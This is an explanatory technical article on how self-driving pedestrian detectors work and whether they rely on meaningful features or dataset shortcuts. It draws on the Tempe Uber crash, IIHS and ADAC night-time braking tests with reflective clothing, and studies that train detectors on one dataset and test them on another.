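# Checking whether self-driving perception systems recognise pedestrians by meaningful features

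## How pedestrian detectors work and why their grounds for recognition matter

A pedestrian detector is a model that takes sensor data, usually a camera image, and returns boxes around people, each with a confidence score. Self-driving cars use its output to decide when to brake or steer around somebody, and many ordinary cars use it for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver does not react. Most current detectors are deep neural networks, which are trained on examples rather than given a description of what a person looks like. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian in a large collection of road images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's millions of weights until its boxes closely match the annotators'.

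A network trained like this can score well on test images while relying on things that merely accompany pedestrians in its dataset, such as a kind of background, a style of clothing or the noise of a particular camera. On a road where those things are missing, it may fail to find people in plain view. Engineers therefore have reason to ask what a detector relies on to recognise pedestrians, as well as how often it recognises them. A feature audit is a planned check of which evidence a detector's output depends on. It is unclear how much such an audit can add to the argument that a vehicle is safe.

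### From image to box

Suppose a car's forward camera records a woman standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead. In a high-definition image she might be 80 pixels tall.

The frame first passes through a stack of convolutional layers that extract features. Each layer slides small numerical filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each location matches each filter. Filters in the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to combinations such as a wheel, a shoulder or a stretch of kerb. The last layer produces a coarse grid in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers that summarise a region of the image. That region is usually larger than the woman, so the numbers for the cell over her body also carry information about the kerb and the parked car behind her, and nothing in the design separates this from the information about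 her.

The network next generates candidate boxes, commonly by placing a fixed set of tall and wide template boxes, in several sizes, at every cell of the grid. For each template, it computes a score for every category and four numbers that shift and stretch the template to fit the object better. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) uses a detector of this kind, RetinaNet, in its experiments. A single frame can yield tens of thousands of candidates, nearly all containing only road, sky or buildings.

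A confidence threshold then removes most candidates. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes confidence as a measure of how likely the category is to be right. It is the network's own estimate, and a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the network is right 80% of the time. With the threshold at 0.5, a candidate that scores 0.49 never reaches the rest of the car's software.

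Several of the surviving boxes will usually surround the same woman, since neighbouring templates all fit her tolerably well. The last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. In a crowd the same step can delete a correct box around a second person who stands close to the first. (Some newer detectors output a short list of boxes directly and skip this step.)

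### Hits, misses and the miss rate

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If an annotated box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size shifted 10 pixels to the right, the two share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, it falls to 0.33. Evaluators commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5, so the first box counts as a hit and the second does not, although the difference would matter little to a driver.

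An annotated pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. A box that matches no annotated pedestrian is a false positive, or ghost object. The miss rate is the share of annotated pedestrians that the detector misses. If it finds 188 of the 200 pedestrians in a test set, its miss rate is 6%.

That figure depends on the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold detects some pedestrians who would otherwise be missed, but it also produces more false positives, and a car that brakes hard for a false positive endangers the traffic behind it. Many benchmarks therefore report a miss rate averaged over a range of false positives per image. Another common summary, average precision, combines the share of returned boxes that are correct with the share of pedestrians found, across all thresholds.

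Fraunhofer gives a detection rate of over 99% as an example of what safety engineers usually expect, and notes that current networks fall short of it. It also objects to the habit of reporting one averaged metric for a whole test set, because engineers can learn little or nothing from it about where the model is weak.

These metrics also don't account for when a miss happens. The miss rate counts a miss at 100 metres the same as one at 10 metres, though only the nearer one is likely to kill somebody. Lyssenko and colleagues followed individual pedestrians through video sequences as the car approached. In one sequence, the detector first found the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost them about a quarter of a second later. The team did not tune the detector for top performance because they wanted a variety of errors to study, so this example is weak evidence of how often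 a production system would do the same.

### How training produces a shortcut

During training, a numerical penalty measures how far the network's boxes and categories are from the annotations. The annotations show where each pedestrian is but not which pixels the network should use to recognise them, so a correct detection lowers the penalty equally whether the network relied on the pavement or on the pedestrian's legs.

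Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gave this problem its standard description in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same arrangement very well. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

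At least three rules would have solved the original task: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images of the same kind cannot distinguish between these rules. This matters a great deal for pedestrian detection because developers routinely split one collection of recordings at random into training and test sets, so whatever appears alongside pedestrians in training also appears alongside them in testing.

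Which shortcut a model learns depends partly on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule in their toy task. Convolutional networks have other weaknesses, including a strong reliance on texture. A standard network labelled a picture of a cat as an elephant when the cat's outline was filled with elephant skin. They also describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays. It did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. A pedestrian detector could learn a similar shortcut from a road dataset if one camera recorded the busy city centre and another the empty suburbs. Adding more data does not reliably help, because very large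 datasets have systematic biases too.

An older name for success on the wrong grounds is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's posture and expression. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a January 2026 review by Pathak, Gupta and Jain, describes the machine version formally. Let $x$ be the whole input, $y$ the correct label and $z$ some part of the input that has no causal connection with the label. If $P(y \mid z) \approx P(y \mid x)$ in the training data, a model that uses only $z$ does almost as well there as one that uses everything. Its errors rise once the relation between $z$ and $y$ changes. The review lists object detection among the affected tasks, because scenery such as sky or road, rather than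 the object's shape, can trigger detections.

### The person, the context and the artefact

A road image contains three kinds of evidence for recognising a pedestrian. Meaningful features belong to the person, namely body parts, outline or, in video, gait. They should remain reliable in new places because people everywhere have heads and legs. Context is the pedestrian's surroundings, such as a pavement, a zebra crossing or a bus stop. A dataset artefact is a pattern that accompanies pedestrians in the collected data but is not part of being a pedestrian, such as a colour cast from the camera that filmed most of them. Some properties are hard to classify, such as reflective clothing, which is on the body but does not make someone a pedestrian.

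The hard line to draw runs between useful context and artefact. A pavement does make a pedestrian likelier, and a detector that ignored this would throw away information. The argument for using it is plain probability. The odds that a patch of image contains a person equal the odds for that kind of place multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence. Suppose that a dim outline at night is 20 times as likely to appear if a person is there as if nobody is. If the prior odds beside a kerb are 1 to 10, the result is 2 to 1, or 67%. If the prior odds in a motorway lane are 1 to 1,000, the same outline yields 1 to 50, or 2%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, a detector that weighed the evidence perfectly would report the person at the kerb and drop the person on the motorway. (The numbers are invented, and a neural network performs no such sum explicitly, though training pushes it towards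 something similar.)

But people do sometimes walk on motorways, such as drivers leaving broken-down cars and road workers setting up cones. They are rare in the data, and they meet traffic at its fastest. Relying on context is therefore statistically sound for the average image but dangerous for these people. The danger is smaller in good light. If the visual evidence favours a person by 10,000 to 1, the motorway pedestrian gets a probability of 91% and passes the threshold. Context is harmful when the person is far away, badly lit or half hidden, which is also when it helps most on an ordinary street.

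It is impossible to tell from the image alone which side is right. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it. They also note that context influences human vision, but that people cope much better than networks when it is missing. A sensible compromise would let surroundings raise a detector's confidence but still require it to detect a clearly visible person when the pavement is gone. Even this rule depends on where the vehicle will drive. Paving stones are dependable context for a shuttle confined to a pedestrian precinct, but relying on them is a shortcut for a car on a rural road.

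### What an average can hide

The safety reason for caring about all this shows up in simple arithmetic. Imagine a detector that partly relies on some cue, and a test set in which 98% of the pedestrians have that cue. The detector misses 5% of the pedestrians with the cue and 45% of those without it. The overall miss rate is

$$0.98 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 45\% = 5.8\%.$$

Now the car drives a route where 30% of the pedestrians lack the cue:

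$$0.70 \times 5\% + 0.30 \times 45\% = 17\%.$$

The same detector responds to each kind of pedestrian in the same way on the test set and on the route, and only the mix of pedestrians differs. Out of 1,000 people, it misses 58 on the test set and 170 on the route, and 135 of those 170 lack the cue.

The weakness barely changes the test score. A detector that missed every pedestrian without the cue would still have an overall miss rate of only 6.9%. Splitting the results by cue can help, but only if someone has thought of the cue and labelled it. Even then, a test set of 1,000 pedestrians contains only 20 people without the cue. If the detector misses nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 26% to 66%.

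The split would also not show the cause. The people without the cue may have stood farther away or in the dark, and the detector may never have used the cue. To find out, an auditor has to change only the cue. The cause determines which new roads are dangerous. A detector that fails because of darkness is dangerous on dark routes, while one that relies on the cue is also dangerous on bright routes where the cue is missing.

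A detector that relies on a shortcut tends to miss the same person repeatedly, because a person who lacks the cue in one frame usually still lacks it ten frames later. A car's camera delivers many frames a second, but these extra chances to find a pedestrian help less than they would if misses were independent. If a 45% miss rate applied independently to each frame, the chance of missing somebody in ten consecutive frames would be about 0.03%.

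### The Tempe collision

The clearest example of how recognition errors affect braking is a fatal crash that investigators reconstructed almost moment by moment. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system under development, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's records and published the sequence of events.

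| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
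| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software mishandled each change in her category. It predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a typical goal for its category; a vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the history and treated her as a new object. It gave objects in the category "other" no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were. So for more than four seconds, while the woman was steadily crossing the road, the software treated her as a series of different objects that were either standing still or moving along the next lane.

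The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such a case while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Throughout that second, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed, and the design ruled out hard braking merely to soften an impact. At 0.2 seconds the car sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown. It hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

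The system also assigned no explicit goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, which never happened here. This design was poorly suited to the road. In June 2018 the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in one day along a stretch of about 500 feet with no pavements, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing midblock.

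The Tempe case is not evidence that a detector had learned to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks. The system had no jaywalking goal to assign because of a design assumption that engineers put into the prediction software, and nobody showed that this was a learned artefact. The NTSB report is confusing on this point. One passage gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian, but the later analysis separates the two matters: the system could identify pedestrians in general but failed to identify this one, and it also had no jaywalking goal to assign. The bicycle or the darkness may have caused the failed classification, but the investigators did not test such explanations, so the cause remains unknown. The classifications in the table after the first one came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so the case is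 not direct evidence about camera-based detectors either.

The Tempe crash showed that a wrong or unstable category can be as dangerous as failing to detect a pedestrian, and that the danger depends on the downstream software. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it kept an object's history when its category changed, could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the software included other changes too, the result doesn't show which change would have saved her. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled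 during automated driving, and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### From a weak detector to a safety argument

On the Tempe trip, the system reported no sensor or system failure, and the software did what its designers had specified. Safety engineers call this kind of limitation a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed but its specification or performance is not good enough. The term comes from the international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that makes such a limitation cause hazardous behaviour. In the arithmetic example, the insufficiency is the detector's dependence on the cue, and the triggering condition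 is a pedestrian without that cue.

A developer who wants to put a vehicle on the road has to argue that the remaining insufficiencies are tolerable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The strength of that argument depends a good deal on how the use is defined. Fraunhofer suggests, for example, that developers could limit a claim about pedestrian detection to people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away, with less than half of the body hidden.

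Many safety cases are diagrams in goal structuring notation, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines. The claim to establish, or goal, is at the top. It branches into narrower claims, and every branch should end in evidence such as a test report. Other symbols show the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the reasoning that connects one level to the next. The reasoning is as necessary as the evidence, because a test report alone does not establish how a system will perform on the road.

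For the imaginary detector above, the top claim might be that the car's emergency braking is acceptably safe on a certain route. One branch would contain the claim that the detector misses no more than 6% of the pedestrians there, with the test result of 5.8% as evidence. Using that result as evidence assumes that pedestrians on the route resemble those in the test set in every respect on which the detector depends. Developers can easily leave this assumption out of the diagram, but it should be shown. If a feature audit finds that the detector depends on the cue, the developer knows to count how often the cue occurs on the route before trusting the 5.8%. Other branches would have to cover predicting where a person will walk and applying the brakes in time, and even a flawless audit of the detector would not support those claims.

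## Road tests of emergency braking with reflective clothing

Pedestrians on a real route may dress differently from those in a detector's test set, and testers can easily vary clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, and ADAC, a German motoring club, have done so with cars already on sale. Both dressed dummies in different outfits, drove at them in the dark and recorded whether the car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented a collision.

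### Three cars and four outfits

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports IIHS tests of three 2023-model small SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road. Without braking, the car would have hit the dummy.

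The dummy wore all black, all white, black with a retroreflective jacket, or black with retroreflective strips 3 cm wide. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright to a driver whose headlamps are shining on it. The strips sat on the shoulders, elbows, forearms, waist, knees and calves, according to Auto.cz's *Automatické nouzové brzdění má problém s reflexními prvky, říká studie*. This layout helps human drivers, who quickly recognise moving joints as a person walking.

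The researchers lit the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux. They tested every combination of outfit and lighting with the car's low beams on. The averages below come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) and show the percentage by which the car slowed before reaching the dummy, where 100% means it stopped in time.

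| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. The Subaru hit it in one of 53 runs, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting, but the car still slowed by more than 80%.

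The collision shares are a poor guide to how often these cars would hit real people, because they depend on the mix of outfits and lighting that Kidd and Spivey chose. The individual averages are also rough. The researchers made at most three runs per condition and stopped early when a car clearly failed or clearly succeeded, so each figure in the table is based on about four runs. They did no significance tests, and the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% with the white outfit when the lighting doubled may be due to chance.

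The zero results for the reflective strips are more reliable because they recur at all three lighting levels, which probably means about twelve runs per car. A car that slowed for the strips in even 22% of runs would have a 5% chance of not slowing in any of twelve runs.

But some of these zeros don't show whether the strips affected braking. With low beams and no road lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any of the four outfits, so the strips couldn't have made its braking worse. The clearest comparison is the Mazda at 20 lux, which cut its speed by 84% for the black outfit but didn't slow for the same outfit with strips.

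In 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA) found similarly varied results with the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. According to The Brake Report's *nighttime pedestrian detection systems improve*, the cars avoided a pedestrian in this clothing 95% of the time in daylight. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Six cars at their own limits

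ADAC's test, published in October 2026, covered the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The procedure followed the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. ADAC first used adult and child dummies without reflective clothing and found the highest speed at which each car avoided a collision in each scenario. It then changed the dummies' clothes and repeated the test at that speed.

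All six cars avoided the adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When it wore the standardised workwear used by builders, police and ambulance crews, nearly all of them failed to detect it or reacted much too late, according to the ADAC press release that SAZ Aktuell reprinted. Every car avoided the child dummy in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes did so when it wore reflective clothing and a school satchel and ran out from behind a parked car. Even the Mercedes warned too late or braked too little to avoid hitting the dummy in workwear, Heute reported.

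ADAC tested each car at its own reference speed to find out whether a change of clothing made that car perform worse, so the results do not rank the cars. For example, a car that fails with workwear at its reference speed of 50 km/h may still be better at 30 km/h than a car that passes at its reference speed of 30 km/h. ADAC's press release does not give the speeds.

Testing a car at its own limit also makes small delays look serious. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes fully at 9 metres per second squared and stops just short of the dummy. If the car recognises the dummy 0.2 seconds later, it travels another 2.2 metres before braking and hits the dummy at about 23 km/h. The method is therefore good for detecting an effect of clothing, but a collision alone does not show whether the car reacted slightly late or would never have reacted.

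A car may also have succeeded by chance in the run that set its highest successful speed. For the adult dummy this seems fairly unlikely, because all six cars succeeded again when it wore the vest. The press release includes no such control for the child test. That test also changed the clothing and the satchel together, and a satchel alters a child's outline.

### What an outside test can establish

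Both studies test how a visual feature affects braking without needing access to the car's neural network. The dummy, its path and the car's speed stay the same while the surface of the dummy's clothes changes, so a consistent change in braking must come from the clothes. However, the result concerns the whole chain from headlamps to brakes, not just the detector.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like a "segmented form" instead of a complete person. ADAC suspects that the fault lies more in the software that classifies road users than in the sensors. Its spokesman Fabian Faehrmann said in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* that the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, of causing the problem. That would explain why the vest did not affect braking. It also fits the Mazda's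 results, since the car slowed for the jacket but did not respond to strips that reached down to the calves. It does not explain why the Honda did not respond to the jacket. Neither organisation examined the software, and several other causes could produce similar results.

One possible explanation is camera exposure. A bright strip can saturate part of the image, and if the camera compensates by darkening the whole frame, it may lose the black-clad body between the strips. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the Mazda's results well, because the car still slowed for the jacket, which has a much larger reflective area than the strips.

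An explanation based on the headlamps is harder to rule out. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they light a pedestrian's legs more strongly than the chest. A strip on the calf can therefore return more light than the same strip on a vest, and the apparent effect of height may be due to brightness. The headlamps certainly affected braking. When Kidd and Spivey switched to high beams on the unlit road, the Honda's speed reduction for the black outfit rose from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. They did not test the strips with high beams.

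Sensor fusion, the step that combines data from different sensors, is unlikely to be the common cause of the fault. ADAC's six cars included both camera-only systems and ones with radar, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, and the weakness appeared in both designs. Fusion could cause such a fault if, for instance, the software required the camera to confirm that an object on the radar is a person before allowing hard braking.

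Finally, a car may recognise a hazard without braking for it, as the Uber vehicle in Tempe did. ADAC observed similar behaviour in an earlier test in artificial rain and fog. avto.info's *100-odstotno delujoča asistenca ne obstaja* describes a Mercedes CLA that detected a pedestrian, began to brake and stopped braking a second later, and a Tesla Model Y that recognised obstacles and issued warnings but did not perform emergency braking.

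Even if the detector is at fault, it may not have learned a shortcut. It may rely on the human outline, which is a meaningful feature, and fail because the reflective strips break up that outline. Or it may have learned to expect dark, plain clothes because most pedestrians in its night-time training images wore them, which would be a dataset artefact. A third possibility is that it learned to associate bright bands near the ground with traffic cones and barriers. More training images of people in workwear might help in all three cases, but who else is at risk depends on the explanation. Joggers with reflective ankle bands, for example, would be at greater risk under the third explanation than under the other two.

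At 20 lux, changing the outfit from black to white cut the Mazda's speed reduction from 84% to 32%, even though plain white clothing has no strips that could segment the body. The same change raised the Honda's speed reduction from 39% to 62%. The two systems seem to depend on different things, so a single explanation may not fit both.

Anyone whose safety case claims that the Mazda's AEB protects people wearing such strips at night would have to withdraw or limit that claim, whether or not the cause of the failure is known, because the tests found a triggering condition. Knowing the cause is still necessary to decide how far to limit the claim, since it is impossible to test every garment.

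### A test that would separate the causes

A follow-up should start with a car that stops reliably for the black-clad dummy, at a speed well below the highest at which it can stop in time, so that a slight delay in braking does not cause a collision. Ten runs per condition, in random order, would be a reasonable minimum. Changes to the test are useful only when the rival explanations predict different results for them.

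| Change to the black-clad dummy | If glare upsets the camera | If strips break up the outline | If low strips resemble cones or barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective strips on a stand just outside the car's path, none on the dummy | Car fails to brake | Car brakes | Car brakes |
| Matt white strips in the original positions, under street lighting | Car brakes | Car fails to brake | Car fails to brake |
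| Reflective strips only on the chest, then only on the calves, with equal light returned | Similar results | Some effect in both positions | Car fails only with calf strips |

The strips compared in the last row need to be equally bright, so testers would have to measure their brightness from the camera's position and dim the lower ones with a filter. Otherwise the comparison would again mix the effect of the strips' height with the effect of the headlamps. Real systems may also combine several of these weaknesses, which would make the results less clear than the table suggests.

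Changing the clothing alone cannot show whether the detector missed the dummy or the software detected it but did not brake. The best evidence would be the car's own list of detected objects, with categories and confidence scores, but getting it usually requires the manufacturer's help. Dashboard warnings are easier to obtain. Kidd and Spivey filmed the instrument cluster during their runs, and a pedestrian warning before a collision would suggest that the system had recognised the dummy, even if late. Researchers can make many of the same clothing changes more precisely in edited images, but only a track test includes the real headlamps, camera and brakes.

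### Whether systems are tuned to the dummy

Test organisations use dummies built to common specifications so that different sensors respond to them as they would to a person. Kidd and Spivey warn that these specifications may encourage narrow designs that work less well on real roads. In the standard IIHS test, the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. Euro NCAP's tests do not vary the clothing either, according to Auto.cz. If developers adjust their systems until they pass such tests, the systems can come to rely on the dummy's outfit, proportions and mechanical stride, which are present on every test track but much less common on a street.

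Manufacturers have a clear incentive to fit their software to the test dummy, and IIHS writes that they are already working on night-time performance in response to its ratings. That does not show they have fitted their software to the dummy, and the test results only weakly support the idea.

The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-best rating, in the IIHS night test, but it hit the dummy in 84% of runs. Tuning to the test's dark clothes doesn't explain this gap well, because the Honda also did badly with the black outfit, which is close to the standard one, and on the lit crosswalk it slowed more for white clothing than for black. The Mazda's results fit that explanation better at 20 lux, where it slowed most for black, but with no road lighting it slowed more for the jacket and for white. The Subaru, which had the top rating, "superior", stopped for almost everything.

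ADAC's results can't settle the question, because the chosen speed ensured that the cars would brake successfully for pedestrians in ordinary dark clothing. All six cars also braked successfully for a pedestrian wearing a vest that the standard tests do not include.

A better test would use a second dummy of another make and clothes that reflect little but still differ from the standard outfit, such as a long coat or a patterned dress. Tuning to the standard dummy would be a serious explanation if braking got worse with these too, but a poor one if only reflective clothing caused trouble. Kidd and Spivey recommend that test organisations add outfits to their programmes. Choosing the outfits at random from a large set would be wise, because developers could tune a system to four announced outfits almost as easily as to one.

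### Repairs and advice to pedestrians

ADAC has called on manufacturers to fix the problem quickly and expects software updates to be enough in many cases, citing the Mercedes and the child as proof that recognition is possible. Kidd and Spivey, however, conclude that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle. An update may not fix a camera that performs badly in glare. Neither the IIHS release nor the dpa-AFX report includes a reply from a manufacturer. Pedestrian AEB has been compulsory in newly registered cars since July 2026, but, as dpa-AFX notes, the law does not require it to work for pedestrians in this clothing.

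ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing, and parents to send their children to school in it. In poor visibility, a driver may notice someone in dark clothes only from about 25 metres away, compared with as much as 140 metres for someone in reflective clothing, according to ADAC figures in tv3.lt's *ADAC bandymas atskleidė pavojingą automobilių saugumo sistemų trūkumą*. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 26 metres to stop, so dark clothes leave no margin and reflective clothing leaves more than 100 metres. On those figures, the advice is plainly right for roads full of human drivers. But it depends entirely on the driver seeing the pedestrian, so a driverless car would provide the same benefit only if its perception system also recognised pedestrians in reflective clothing from much farther away.

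## Testing detectors on unfamiliar datasets and on subgroups of pedestrians

Road datasets show thousands of real people in their own clothes, whereas a track test can cover only a handful of outfits on one or two dummies. Researchers can therefore use these datasets to find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for on a track. They either test a detector on a dataset that was not used to train it or compare its miss rates for different groups of pedestrians. Both approaches have found large weaknesses, but researchers have had much more difficulty explaining them.

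### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, trained leading detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on another without further training. They used three datasets. Caltech comes from ten hours of video recorded in Los Angeles and has 42,782 images but only 1,273 different people, because the same person appears in frame after frame. CityPersons covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, with 19,238 people in its 2,975 training images. EuroCity Persons has about 200,000 people from 31 cities in 12 countries, and the team used only its daytime images.

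The miss rates below are averages over confidence thresholds that produce between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image. They cover only the "reasonable" subset, which is pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The dataset before each arrow was used for training.

| Detector | CityPersons → CityPersons | Caltech → CityPersons | Caltech → Caltech | CityPersons → Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
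| CSP (specialised) | 11.0% | 43.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| BGCNet (specialised) | 8.8% | 41.4% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, adapted to pedestrians | 15.4% | 46.9% | 8.7% | 21.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, same network without the adaptations | 24.1% | 52.4% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 11.2% | 36.5% | 6.2% | 8.8% |

A fair comparison of a detector's performance on familiar and unfamiliar data keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. On Caltech's images, CSP missed 5.0% of pedestrians after training on Caltech and 12.1% after training on CityPersons. On CityPersons' images, it missed 11.0% after training on CityPersons and 43.7% after training on Caltech. Comparing one trained detector across two test sets is misleading, because some test sets are easier. Cascade R-CNN, for example, did better on Caltech than on CityPersons even though it was trained on CityPersons.

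Hasan and colleagues blame part of the problem on specialised designs. Developers had adjusted details such as template boxes and image scaling until their detectors did well on popular benchmarks. The effect is clearest in the two versions of Faster R-CNN. After training on CityPersons, the adapted version did much better than the general one on CityPersons but worse on Caltech. However, when both were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, the adapted version did better.

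The other part of the problem was the training data. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons was 10.9% after training on EuroCity Persons, slightly lower than after training on CityPersons itself. After training on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of 90,000 surveillance and street images, its miss rate on Caltech was 3.2%, about half its rate after training on Caltech. A detector therefore doesn't have to perform worse on an unfamiliar dataset if its training data are varied enough.

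These detectors are now several generations old, but evaluation habits have changed less. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes the reasonable subset of CityPersons as still the most common test. This subset leaves out the hardest cases. APD, the best detector in the paper's comparison, has a miss rate of 8.8% on it and 46.6% for pedestrians with more than about a third of the body hidden.

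A 2026 paper in *Descriptor* introduces LYNRED-MDS, a dataset of thermal and colour images, and tests how well a detector trained on one dataset works on others. The researchers took YOLOv8n, a small general detector already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, trained it further on one dataset at a time, and tested it on the others. Models trained on the LLVIP dataset did poorly elsewhere, although LLVIP is far larger than most of the others. Training on LYNRED-MDS gave the second-best transfer on three of five target datasets. The researchers warn that one network and one metric cannot support broad conclusions, and the result is even weaker evidence about the detectors in production cars. Still, it suggests that neither general pretraining nor a large dataset reliably makes a detector work well on unfamiliar datasets.

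### Why a drop does not prove a shortcut

CSP may have learned something peculiar to Los Angeles, but its 43.7% doesn't prove this, because the two datasets also differ in ways that would worsen the results of a detector that used no shortcut.

The least obvious difference between datasets is in their annotation rules. Caltech's annotators used a broad definition of a pedestrian, which *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) illustrates with a seated person and somebody walking through an enclosed corridor above the street. A detector that had learned a narrower definition would be marked as missing both. Box shapes also differ. In Caltech and CityPersons, every box has the same ratio of height to width, so a person 100 pixels tall and standing side-on might get a box 40 pixels wide, while a dataset with tight boxes might give the same person one only 19 pixels wide. The IoU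 of these two boxes is 0.48, so a detector that had learned one rule and was tested on the other would be given a miss and a false positive even though it found the person.

Differences in box shape may explain an odd result in the study by Hasan and colleagues. After training on EuroCity Persons, CSP had a miss rate of 19.4% on EuroCity Persons but only 11.5% on CityPersons. A shortcut peculiar to the training data should produce the opposite pattern. But CSP constrains the shape of its boxes, which suits CityPersons better than EuroCity Persons, where the shape is not fixed. Cascade R-CNN has no such constraint, and its miss rate was 6.9% on EuroCity Persons and 10.9% on CityPersons. The researchers did not test this explanation.

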